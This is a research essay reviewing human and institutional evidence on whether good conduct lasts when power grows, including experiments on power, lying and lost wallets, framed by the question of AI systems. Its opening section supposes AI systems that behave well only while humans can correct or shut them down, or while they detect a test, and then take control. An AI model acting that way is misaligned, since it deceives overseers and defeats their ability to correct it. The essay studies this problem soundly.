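# Whether Good Conduct Lasts When Power Grows: Human and Institutional Evidence and Its Bearing on AI

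## The question and four explanations of changed conduct

The King Lear problem is the difficulty of predicting how people will behave once they hold power over someone, when the only evidence is how they behaved before. Holden Karnofsky named it in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes. His concern was that an AI system may behave well while humans can modify it or shut it down, and that this good behavior may not continue once AI systems are in control. In Shakespeare's play, Lear asks his daughters to declare their love before he divides his kingdom, and he shares it between the two who flatter him. Once they rule, they treat him with contempt, so the devotion he had seen depended on his still having a kingdom to give.

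Nobody has a clean test for whether an AI system's good conduct would last if it gained power. While developers build and test a system, they decide whether to change, discard or release it. Later, large numbers of such systems might work with little supervision and have real opportunities to take control permanently. A system that can tell the two situations apart may act differently in each. Giving a system a real chance to take over would be dangerous, so testers would have to use a fake one, which shows only how the system acts when the chance is fake.

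Karnofsky draws a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to run their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and by working out how the cheating device functioned. There is no safe way to run the equivalent of a road test on an AI that could overpower its makers, and the second method requires a better understanding of the AI's inner workings than its makers may have.

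The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the same difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes", since a failure in the dangerous case may leave nobody able to correct it. He does not think this alone makes prediction hopeless. He is confident that a good friend, Bob, would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. In a talk on the same theme, Carlsmith (2025) based that confidence on Bob's past behavior and on what everyone knows about human beings, but also mentioned that Bob would not want to go to prison. Fear of prison is a different kind of reason, because it would no longer apply if Bob could act with impunity.

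### Principals, agents and dispositions

The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons, the principal, engage another person, the agent, to perform a service that involves some delegated authority. They argue that if both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will probably not always act in the principal's best interests. The terms also apply more widely, without any contract. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf someone acts, and an agent is whoever acts, whether a person, an organization or an AI system. Leverage is what the agent can do to the principal, or refuse the principal, without anyone being able to stop it. A bookkeeper who alone knows the bank passwords has more leverage than one whose employer signs every check.

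A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. It can exist even if those circumstances never arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), calling it fragile means only that it would break if struck. Similarly, a clerk may be disposed to steal when nobody can find out, but retire without having stolen anything because the chance never came.

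Philosophers have found two complications in that analysis. First, a disposition can be "masked". Packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking when it falls, but the glass is still fragile. Supervision may mask a clerk's dishonesty in the same way. Second, a disposition can be "finkish", meaning that the circumstances that would display it also create or remove it. The standard example is a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire finds it live, although it was dead until the test began. If power changes people, it acts somewhat like the device, because it alters the dispositions it would display.

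### Selection, disclosure, corruption and incentive shift

Carlsmith's talk includes the example of an office worker who could embezzle from an employer, and a fuller version of it can illustrate all four explanations. Suppose a clerk processes invoices for six years and no money goes missing. The firm then makes her finance manager, with sole control of the accounts, and two years later a large sum is missing.

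The selection explanation is that certain kinds of people are more likely to gain power. Perhaps the clerk who lobbied for the manager's job was already likely to misuse it, and several more scrupulous colleagues never applied. The political scientist Brian Klaas argues in *Corruptible* that power attracts corruptible people. Part of his evidence concerns the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which student volunteers played guards and prisoners. In 2007, researchers placed two advertisements in different college towns, one for "a psychology study of prison life" and one that did not mention prison. People who answered the prison advertisement scored far higher on abusive and power-hungry traits.

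Institutions affect who wants to join them. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that Indian students who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to prefer public sector jobs. Cheating on the task also predicted misconduct in office among civil servants, which suggests that the students' result is relevant outside the laboratory. Klaas reports the opposite pattern in Denmark, where the civil service is clean and the honest students wanted to join it. Selection alone explains why managers might steal more than clerks do, but it doesn't explain this clerk's six honest years unless something was holding the clerk back.

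According to the disclosure explanation, power lets people act on motives they already had. The clerk wanted the money all along but had no way to take it when she worked at the invoice desk. The corruption explanation is that holding power changes a person's motives for the worse. On this account, the clerk was honest when she took the post, and two years of answering to nobody led her to think of the firm's money as partly hers.

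The choice between these two is very old. In *Life of Sulla*, the Greek biographer Plutarch describes how the Roman general, having won a civil war, had six thousand captives cut to pieces within earshot of the senate while he calmly told the senators to attend to his speech. Sulla's rival Marius had been harsh from the start, and power only made him harsher. But Sulla had used his early success moderately, and from his youth he had wept easily out of pity. Plutarch asks whether fortune had changed Sulla's nature or authority had revealed a baseness that was always there, and he leaves the question for another treatise.

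In the incentive-shift explanation, the clerk's motives are the same in both jobs, and no worse than most people's, but she has more to gain from betrayal as a manager. She can now take a great deal at little risk, whereas at the invoice desk she could have taken a little and would almost certainly have lost her job. Carlsmith points out that firms do not need to rely on saintly employees because they also have security measures, the law and social disapproval. As those safeguards weaken, an agent with the same motives has more ways of taking power that are likely to work.

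A line of algebra shows how close some of these explanations are. Let G be what she gains from a theft that nobody discovers, q the chance of discovery, P the cost to her of discovery, and H the weight she gives to honesty and loyalty. If she weighs the matter coolly, she steals when

(1 − q)G − qP > H.

Promotion raises G and lowers q. Under incentive shift, H is ordinary and the left side has grown past it. Under disclosure, H was always unusually low, but the left side was even lower in her old job. Under corruption, H itself falls. Under selection, the people who become managers are those with a low H. The border between disclosure and incentive shift is a matter of degree, because it depends on how many people in her position would have done the same.

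The explanations do not exclude one another. Lord Acton wrote "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" in an April 1887 letter to the historian Mandell Creighton, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, about whether historians should judge popes and kings more leniently than other people. In the next sentence he says great men are almost always bad, even when they have influence without authority, which is closer to the selection explanation. In the sentence before the quoted line, he complains that the powerful escape legal responsibility, which is a point about incentives.

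Some of the apparent change may also occur without any change in character. Klaas, quoted in Leading Blog (2022), lists four reasons why power looks more corrupting than it is. Leaders sometimes have only bad options and get "dirty hands" from choosing the lesser evil. For example, a manager who had to dismiss someone will have a harsher record than a clerk who never had to. Leaders also learn to do wrong more effectively, have more opportunities to do it, and are watched more closely.

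### Power by lot, and what the principal should do

If the firm had chosen the manager by lottery, selection could not explain the manager's conduct. The remaining explanations make different predictions about how the winner would behave.

| Explanation | Conduct of someone who gains power by lot | What the principal should do |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | No worse than that of anyone else in the draw | Change who applies and how to choose among them |
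| Disclosure | Worse at once for some winners and not for others; their earlier motives show which | Learn the candidates' motives before handing over power |
| Corruption | Worse with time, even for winners who began with good motives, and slow to recover after they lose power | Keep power limited, brief or shared |
| Incentive shift | Worse for most winners once betrayal pays, and better again once it stops paying | Let audits, penalties and the value of the job grow along with the power |

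*How to prevent leadership hubris*, by Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which 144 of 864 students were appointed leaders by a knowledge test, by lot or by a mixture of the two. Leaders who had been more selfish in an earlier game tended to divide money more selfishly, with a correlation of 0.41. This gives some support to disclosure, though earlier selfishness accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in how selfishly leaders divided the money.

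A principal who acts on the wrong explanation can make conduct worse. Short terms of office give power less time to corrupt a manager, but under incentive shift they make theft more tempting, because a manager who must leave next year anyway has less to lose from dismissal. Hanna and Wang estimate that choosing applicants for high ability would not change their average propensity for corrupt behavior, so a principal worried about selection has to screen for honesty itself, which is harder to test.

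### How much a good record proves

A principal learns little from good conduct under supervision, according to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose that a subordinate is either always reliable or reliable only while weak, and that the principal initially considers the two equally likely. Under control, an always-reliable subordinate behaves well 99% of the time and the other kind 95% of the time (the figures are invented for illustration). One good act multiplies the odds that the subordinate is always reliable by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Ten independent good acts multiply those odds by about 1.51, which raises the probability from 50% to about 60%.

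Suppose instead that the subordinate gets one real opportunity to betray the principal and profit by it. The always-reliable kind behaves well 95% of the time and the other kind 30% of the time. A single good act multiplies the odds that the subordinate is the always-reliable kind by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.17, which raises the probability from 50% to 76%. It would take about 28 good acts under control to raise it as much. But the test is risky. At even odds, the chance of betrayal is 37.5%, the average of 5% and 70%.

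Bad conduct under supervision is much more informative than good conduct, so supervision is better at exposing unreliable agents than at confirming reliable ones. If a reliable agent has a 1% chance of a lapse and an unreliable agent has a 5% chance, a single lapse lowers the principal's confidence that the agent is reliable from 50% to about 17%.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- The acts are independent once the subordinate's kind is fixed. If all ten came from the same routine under the same watchful supervisor, they might be worth little more than one, which leaves the principal at about 51%.
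- The principal can tell a good act from a well-hidden bad one. Karnofsky calls failure here the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed clean for years while doping.
- The subordinate believes that the opportunity is real. One who suspects a test will behave as if under control, and the 95 against 30 shrinks toward 99 against 95.
- There are only two kinds of subordinate, and neither changes. This rules out corruption, under which someone could honestly pass the first test and fail in the third year. It also ignores stakes, and a person who leaves $1,000 alone may not leave $1 million.

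If an unreliable subordinate imitated a reliable one perfectly while under control, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. The principal would learn nothing from any number of good acts, and the principal's trust would depend entirely on the starting odds. Carlsmith can trust Bob because long experience of human beings had made the odds that a friend is reliable very good before Bob did anything.

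Figures for the starting odds, and for conduct when the opportunity is real, have to come from people who actually gained power or escaped notice. Psychologists have given volunteers power at random, tested honesty when nobody seemed to be looking, and asked why people obey rules. Economists have worked out what an agent will do as its leverage grows, and have studied professionals whose clients cannot judge their work. The historical cases involve larger stakes. They include governors and trading companies months away from their rulers, slave soldiers and eunuchs whom rulers chose for loyalty, armies able to overthrow the governments they served, trusted employees who became thieves or spies, and rulers who gave up power they could have kept. Laboratory experiments can rule out selection because they assign power by chance, but the sums are small and the power lasts about an hour. The governors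 and generals had much more to gain, but almost none were chosen by lot, so selection can't be ruled out as an explanation for their conduct.

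## Whether holding power changes a person

For two decades, most psychologists who study the effects of power have worked from the approach-inhibition theory. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) defines power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. It distinguishes power from status, which is the respect that others grant; authority, which comes with an institutional role; and dominance, which is behavior aimed at getting power. A feared colleague with no title, for example, has power without authority, and perhaps without status.

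### Approach and inhibition

According to the theory, powerful people have more rewards within reach, and fewer people can interfere with them or punish them. These circumstances activate what psychologists call the approach system, which turns attention and effort toward rewards. People with little power face more threats, which activate the inhibition system, so they watch for danger and hold back.

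It follows that powerful people should feel better, notice rewards, think quickly and automatically, act with less restraint, and more readily treat others as means to their own ends, while powerless people should feel worse, notice threats, think carefully and restrain themselves. The working-paper version, *Power, Approach and Inhibition* (2000), adds that people with reduced power pay more attention to others' interests. If so, some of the consideration that subordinates show comes from having less power.

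These changes affect different terms in the inequality for the clerk, who steals when (1 − q)G − qP > H. A manager who thinks mostly about rewards gives more weight to the gain, G. One who has stopped noticing threats underestimates the chance of discovery, q, and the penalty, P. One who has lost sight of other people's interests has a lower H. Only the last change is corruption, and an audit might quickly correct the other two. In the theory, all three changes are responses to a situation, so they should fade when it ends, whereas corruption should be slow to reverse.

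### Power as an amplifier

On a rival view, which is close to the disclosure explanation, power frees people to act on the traits and goals they already have. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015), a review of the field, describes power as giving people the freedom to express themselves, and suggests that individual differences may decide whether the results are good or bad. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) summarizes an early experiment in which students who keep track of their fair share used power selfishly, while students inclined to benefit others did not.

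In Guinote's version of this view, goals matter as well as traits. Power makes people pursue whichever goal is active at the time, and their role or their organization's norms can activate a goal. So the same person might be generous as a head nurse and greedy as a landlord.

A simple equation shows what evidence would separate the two views:

selfish conduct = a + b(power) + c(trait) + d(power × trait)

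Here the trait is something measured in advance, such as dishonesty. If power makes people in general more selfish, b is positive. Incentive shift also produces a positive b, so we cannot separate the two effects using b alone. If power amplifies existing traits, d is positive, and people who differed a little before they gained power differ a lot afterwards. Selection is not in the equation, but outside the laboratory it would appear as a correlation between the trait and holding power.

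### Leaders with real money to divide

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) recruited 478 students from business classes at a Swiss university and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money between themselves and one or three followers, who had no say. The followers were in the same room, but nobody knew who was leading whom. Some leaders had three options and others had four. The payoffs below are in points, and 100 points were worth $5.60.

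| Leader's choice | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (four-option menu only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The instructions labeled the first option as the default and did not use the words "prosocial" or "antisocial". Compared with the default, an antisocial choice always lowered the followers' combined points by six for every five that the leader gained.

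The least powerful leaders, who had one follower and three options, had a predicted probability of .39 of making an antisocial choice of either kind. The probability was .61 with three followers and three options, .59 with one follower and four options, and .78 with three followers and four options. The researchers call these choices corruption, although the leaders broke no rule and took only money that the game offered them.

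The second experiment added a norm and let leaders' power grow. The researchers asked 270 students what a responsible leader would do. About 81% named the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3% the antisocial one, and everyone learned the result before playing. The analysis covers 168 leaders, each of whom made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options. The default paid the leader 100 points and the follower 70, the prosocial option paid 90 each, and the antisocial option paid 150 and 10. Points were worth less than before, at $2 per hundred, but leaders earned about $59 on average over the session.

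Seventy-two randomly selected leaders gained two more followers in the second stage. In the third stage they also gained a fourth option, which gave the leader 250 points and each follower 10. Their predicted probability of choosing antisocially in all five rounds of a stage rose from .20 in the first stage to .25 in the second and .39 in the third. For the other 96 leaders, whose power never grew, the probabilities were .14, .13 and .15. Most of the rise came in the third stage, with the new option. The rise in the second stage, when only the number of followers changed, fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06).

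Many leaders broke a standard they had just endorsed. Among leaders who had not named the antisocial option as the responsible choice, 81% of those whose power grew made an antisocial choice at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those whose power stayed the same.

Weeks earlier, the students had completed a personality questionnaire that measured honesty, among other traits. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices at first, but their conduct worsened about as much as other leaders' when their power grew. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty did not protect leaders from the effects of power. In terms of the equation, they found b and c but no d for honesty.

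That conclusion is a little too strong. Across all the leaders, the more honest still tended to behave better in the last stage, though the correlation was weaker than in the first (−.22, against −.30). The estimate of d is also imprecise. The published figures are compatible with power having up to about 30% less effect on a leader one standard deviation more honest than average. Testosterone was the only trait that amplified power's effect, with power worsening conduct more than twice as much among leaders with high levels as among those with low levels.

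### A bigger temptation or a changed person

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a model in which a leader feels bad about every point taken beyond what the norm allows, and power weakens that feeling, which would be a fall in H. But their experiments changed the temptation along with the power, so leaders with a constant H might have behaved the same way.

The fourth option is the clearest case. In the first experiment, it raised a leader's maximum gain over the default from 50 points ($2.80) to 150 points ($8.40). Nobody could identify a selfish leader, so q was zero and the leader only had to compare G with H. Someone who would give up $5 to avoid cheating a follower would refuse the smaller gain and accept the larger one without having changed as a person.

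How extra followers change the decision is less obvious. An antisocial choice took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to a leader who raids the treasury, taking very little from each citizen. A leader who minds hurting any one person badly would find the antisocial choice easier with three followers. A leader who thinks about totals might find it harder, because a single follower loses 80 points when the leader picks the antisocial option over the prosocial one, while three followers lose 120 between them.

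Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the first experiment with the same points, paid in euros, and analyzed 149 student leaders at another European university. The table compares the shares of their leaders who chose selfishly with the earlier predicted probabilities.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
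| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% (10 of 42) |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% (9 of 34) |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% (23 of 43) |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% (14 of 30) |

The larger menu again made selfish choices much more common, but the extra followers made no difference. Many of the additional selfish leaders chose the new, most lucrative option, which suggests that the fourth option did more than make the third look moderate. The menu effect lost statistical significance when the researchers put back 14 leaders whom they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. Leaders who thought that their followers might identify them may have behaved better.

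Giurge and colleagues found one possible sign that power changes a person. Leaders with three followers scored six or seven points lower on a test of principled moral reasoning, where the average score was 39 out of 100. The test used unrelated dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers. But leaders took it after seeing their payoff options and before choosing among them, so some may already have been justifying to themselves taking the money. The evidence that weaker moral reasoning then led to selfish choices is only suggestive.

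Bendahan and colleagues propose a cleaner test. The experimenter would keep a leader's options toward one follower the same while adding followers and options elsewhere. If the leader then began to treat the first follower worse, the payoffs could not explain the change. Mayors in their last term are roughly the reverse case, since their incentives change while their office stays the same.

### People who seek power

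Outside the laboratory, selection may still explain much of the misconduct people see in the powerful. Kim and Guinote looked for evidence of this in five studies with 1,366 participants. They measured trait dominance, a forceful and assertive way of dealing with others, with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way". They also measured prestige, the feeling that others respect and admire you. The table gives the correlations of dishonesty with dominance and with power.

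| Participants | Measure of dishonesty | Dominance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 students | Reporting high die rolls to win raffle tickets | .26 | Not measured |
| 179 working adults | Lying about a rigged virtual die | .22 | .17 (position at work) |
| 141 students | Excusing dishonest acts | .22 | −.15 (random role as manager or assistant) |
| 178 working adults | Claiming to have solved impossible puzzles | .18 | .08 (writing about having power) |
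| 664 adults | Breaking Covid-19 rules | .14 | .09 (supervisory role at work) |

Dominance predicted dishonesty in all five studies, though never strongly. Power predicted it only in the two studies of people's actual jobs. When the researchers assigned power at random, it had no significant correlation with dishonesty, and the students assigned to be managers were if anything slightly less willing to excuse dishonest acts. The manager role also came with status and responsibility, which may have affected this result. Prestige did not predict dishonesty in any of the studies.

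Bosses in the two workplace studies were also more dominant than other employees. Controlling for dominance and prestige reduced the coefficient on power by about a sixth in each study, from .360 to .299 in one and from .121 to .103 in the other. Because power then no longer predicted dishonesty significantly, Kim and Guinote conclude that the link between the two may come from self-selection. But most of the association remained. Other traits might account for the rest, and so might the opportunities that come with a senior job.

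The direction of cause is also uncertain in the workplace studies, because years of giving orders could make someone more dominant. Kim and Guinote handled this better in the laboratory by measuring dominance at least a week before anyone had a role. Dominant students who then became assistants liked the role less than other assistants did. This supports the selection account's claim that dominant people want power, but it can't show that they get it. As for amplification, the studies found no reliable interaction between power and dominance. The closest result came from the Covid-19 study, where dominance predicted rule-breaking only among people with a supervisory role (p = .053 for the interaction).

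*Does power corrupt?*, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), notes that a good person should avoid power if it corrupts, but should seek it if "the corrupt gain power", to make up for the corrupt people who have it. Cotra suspects that the second pattern is more robust. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who in her view was the same person before he had billions, while he had them and after he lost them. She still sees some ways power can corrupt. Powerful people hear flattery from those who want things from them, get used to a way of life that is hard to give up, and may have to do harm to gain or keep power.

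A reader's reply to Cotra weakens the advice to seek power. People don't know themselves perfectly, so selection also applies to the different people they might turn out to be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that he is ruthless and would misuse power. If the ruthless version of him is four times as likely to gain power as the other version, then the chance that he is ruthless, given that he gained power, is about 31%. If it is nine times as likely, the chance is 50%. So selection can give a well-meaning person a reason to avoid power even if power doesn't change anyone.

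### Pooled results and failed replications

The largest synthesis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey et al., 2025), supports the theory in its title. It combined 1,712 effects from 813 samples with 269,534 participants. People with more power paid more attention to rewards, felt better and acted more freely, and power affected approach more than inhibition. Power influenced behavior mostly through emotion and less through thinking.

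But bolder behavior is not necessarily worse. *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, links power to more helping and speaking up as well as to more aggression and sexual harassment. Sabey, who told the school that "power is like caffeine", takes this as a sign that power magnifies the traits people already have. He may be right, but an average increase in both helping and harassment does not show that kind people did the helping and unkind people did the harassing. To test that, researchers have to measure people's traits before they gain power.

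Actual power and the feeling of power may also have different effects. Wei and Jiao (2025), in a Chinese-language meta-analysis, pooled 261 effects and found that felt power explained behavior better than actual power did. Actual power made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but its direct effect was to make them more inhibited. Perhaps people who hold power are aware of how much depends on them.

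*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from experiments that induced a sense of power, and found no significant overall effect on helpful behavior. It also found no significant effect for any of the three main methods, which were giving people a powerful role, asking them to recall having power, and exposing them to words or ideas about it. Results varied widely between studies, however. Participants with power were 0.75 standard deviations more helpful than those without it when others could see what they did, but 0.37 less helpful when nobody could see, although the confidence interval for the second figure just includes zero. These two figures are based on only 10 and 13 effects, respectively. The published table of individual studies also lists some negative effects with entirely positive confidence intervals, so the exact sizes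 may be unreliable.

Zhang and Wei (2023), in a meta-analysis of 132 samples in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*, found that power was associated with more unethical behavior and status with less. Similarly, Kim and Guinote found that dominance was associated with cheating but prestige was not. This may be because people who behave badly can lose others' respect, and the status that depends on it, but can often keep their power. However, Sturm and Antonakis warn that much of the fieldwork on power cannot rule out selection, and averaging many such studies does not solve that problem.

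Many experiments on power use priming, which puts people in a powerful frame of mind without giving them any power. In the most common version, which Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) used in *From Power to Action*, participants write about a time when they had power over someone. Sturm and Antonakis object that such tasks can create demand effects, in which participants guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. Someone who has just written about being in charge, for example, may act boldly only because they think the experimenter expects it.

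Priming has also done poorly in replications. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell ran three preregistered studies, meaning they fixed their plans before collecting data. In two of the three, standard priming did not make people feel significantly more powerful. A modified version worked in the third, but participants who felt more powerful did not care less about their reputations. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated a 2009 experiment on power over others and freedom from others' influence, with 295 participants instead of 113. The effect on bold, approach-oriented behavior did not recur, and the effect on stereotyping recurred only in part and was considerably smaller.

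The strongest designs give randomly chosen people real control over other people's money, do not tell them that the study is about power, and measure their traits beforehand. Only a few experiments meet all three conditions, and the second one by Bendahan and colleagues comes closest. Their most dependable result, which Giurge and colleagues largely reproduced, is that people take more when a more profitable selfish option becomes available. Incentive shift is enough to explain this result. Neither team took power away to see whether conduct recovered at once, which would have helped distinguish incentive shift from corruption.

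## Honesty when unobserved and consistency across situations

In Plato's *Republic*, a young man named Glaucon tells Socrates about Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting toward his palm. Gyges arranges to go to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

Glaucon uses the story to put to Socrates the claim that people act justly only because they lack the power to be unjust safely. If a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, he says, both would end up doing the same things: "wherever any one thinks that he can safely be unjust, there he is unjust." In the inequality for the clerk, the ring sets the chance of discovery, q, to zero, so only the gain G and the weight of honesty H matter. The claim is then that, with the ring, G would exceed H for everyone.

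To test whether people stay honest when unobserved, a researcher needs subjects who can cheat without anyone finding out, who believe that they can, and who have a lot to gain. The ring of invisibility that Glaucon describes in Plato's *Republic* would let them cheat in secret, but an experimenter who could watch the wearer would take that secrecy away. Glaucon also points out that a man with a reputation for justice receives honors and rewards, so nobody can tell whether he loves justice or the rewards. He therefore imagines a just man whom everybody believes to be unjust, and asks whether he would stay just until he died.

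### Cheating that nobody can trace

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, got around the first difficulty by measuring honesty across a group instead of in each person. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and typed in the result. A roll of one to five paid that number of Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. Participants were told to roll again as often as they liked to check the die, so the number left showing could not reveal a lie. The experimenters could not tell whether any particular student lied, but they knew that honest students would claim each amount about 16.7% of the time. The 389 first-time participants in the basic version claimed the following amounts.

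| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

These shares give a rough estimate of how many people were honest. Presumably nobody lies in order to earn nothing, so the 6.4% who claimed zero were honest people who had rolled a six. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so the honest share was about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%. At most 22% were people who would claim five francs whatever they rolled. Many of the others lied only partly, for example by claiming four francs when they could just as safely have claimed five.

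Partial lies make sense if people care how they look. About 17% of participants should have rolled a five, but 35% claimed to have rolled one, so at least half of those claims were lies. A claim of four was less suspicious. But some participants may have claimed less than the maximum for reasons unrelated to honesty. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 students choose a payment from zero to five francs, with no die and no rule to break, five of them still took less than the maximum.

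Making the students more anonymous changed little. In one version, they took their coins from an envelope and dropped the sealed remainder into a box, so nobody could learn even what a particular student had claimed. In that version, 33% took all five francs, compared with 29% when the experimenters could trace the envelopes.

Experience had a larger effect in this study. Among 111 people who took part twice, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%. They may have become less honest, or they may have learned that nothing happens to people who lie. However, a later synthesis of such studies found that repeated reporting was associated with less lying.

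### Being honest and looking honest

That synthesis, *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016), combined 90 studies of this type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It put the results on a scale where 0 means that a group earned what honest reporting would have earned, and 1 means that everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the largest possible payment was $1 and honest reporting would have earned 50 cents on average, people took home about 62 cents.

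Abeler and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 1,600 new participants to find out why people refrain from lying. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether their draw was high-paying or low-paying. When the researchers raised the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied about a low-paying draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. Claiming a high-paying draw looks much less suspicious when most draws are high-paying, so this result suggests that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to look dishonest. In another experiment, participants lied less when the computer recorded what they had really drawn, which also suggests that they cared about what someone might think.

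Concern for appearances could not explain everything either. Only two of the models that the researchers considered survived all the tests, and both included a wish to be honest as well as a wish to look honest. In a simple version, someone who drew a low result claims a high one when

extra money > c + s × (extra suspicion).

Here c is how much the person minds telling a lie, which is the same for every lie, s is how much they mind suspicion, and the extra suspicion is the increase in the probability an observer would assign to their having lied. Both c and s differ from person to person.

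The H in the clerk's inequality therefore has two parts, the fixed cost c and a part that depends on what other people think, and leverage may affect them differently. Someone who can ignore other people's opinions, or punish anyone who voices a suspicion, has less reason to care about the second part. The fixed cost remains, and only it would restrain Glaucon's just man, since everyone already believes he is unjust.

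### Higher stakes

Stakes in these studies ranged from a few cents to $50, and Abeler and colleagues found almost no relation between the amount and the lying. Each additional dollar changed the average on their scale by −0.005 across studies and by +0.003 across treatments within the same study. Stakes of up to $50 don't justify their conclusion that still larger incentives are unlikely to make everyone lie fully. If both trends were linear and continued, the negative one would eliminate lying after about another $47, and the positive one would make everyone lie fully after about another $255.

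Other studies, with a wider range of people, also found that the size of the stakes had little or no effect on lying. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) reports a die-roll experiment with a broad online sample in the United Kingdom, in which the stakes again made no difference. Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues (2018), in *High stakes*, found that cheating changed little when the stakes rose 500-fold.

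Fear of exposure may explain why lying doesn't increase with the payoff in die-roll experiments. Someone rolling a real die can still worry that a camera or a neighbor might see it. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) removed this worry with a game in which participants picked a number in their heads and then reported whether it matched the die. *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2021) reports their result: people lied more as the payoff rose once they had no reason to fear exposure. This game is closer to Glaucon's ring than the ordinary die roll is, and the result gives his claim some support.

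Le Maux and colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment with 560 participants in France. Their software recorded the true number, so the researchers could identify every lie, though they promised anonymity and no punishment. Participants lied much less when they could claim up to €24 than when the maximum was €6 or 60 cents. Together, the two experiments suggest that a larger prize also makes people worry more about looking like liars, and that this worry can outweigh the attraction of the money when someone might find out.

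Whether a lie has a victim also matters. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined 565 experiments, including games in which one participant earns more by misleading another. Le Maux and colleagues report that in this meta-analysis higher payoffs increased lying in such games, but not in private die rolls and similar tasks. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that even studies with the same simple coin-flip design differ too much to combine meaningfully. The same objection weakens the exact average of 0.234, but the general pattern does not depend on averaging, because people made even the least profitable claims in almost every treatment.

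### Lost wallets

For the field experiment in *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant told an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office that he had found the wallet in the street, then hurried out. Each wallet was a transparent card case holding a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained the equivalent of $13.45.

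Employees contacted the owner in 40% of cases when there was no money and in 51% when there was. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15, and the reporting rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. On average, a sample of 299 people had predicted that reporting in the United States would fall from 73% to 55% as the money increased, and 279 leading economists had predicted a fall from 69% to 66%. Only 18% of the first group and 29% of the economists predicted a rise.

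Cohn and colleagues attribute the result partly to concern for the owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which was useful only to the owner. The researchers attribute the rest to what they call theft aversion, the discomfort of seeing oneself as a thief. In surveys, people thought that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. If so, H in the clerk's inequality rises with G, at least over small amounts, and sometimes rises faster than G.

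However, a stranger had seen these employees accept the wallet, and many had colleagues nearby. The researchers found that security cameras, other people in the room and state laws on lost property did not meaningfully change the effect of the money. They also collected some of the wallets and found more than 98% of the money still inside. This makes fear of punishment a poor explanation, but employees may still have wanted to look honest to the owner or their employer.

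The differences between countries are harder to interpret. China had the lowest reporting rate for wallets without money, at 7%, but Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary people there seldom use email. When they left 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai with a code that opened the messaging app WeChat, 59.3% of recipients made contact. They caution against comparing the two rates directly because the designs differ, but the original rate may reflect email habits as much as honesty.

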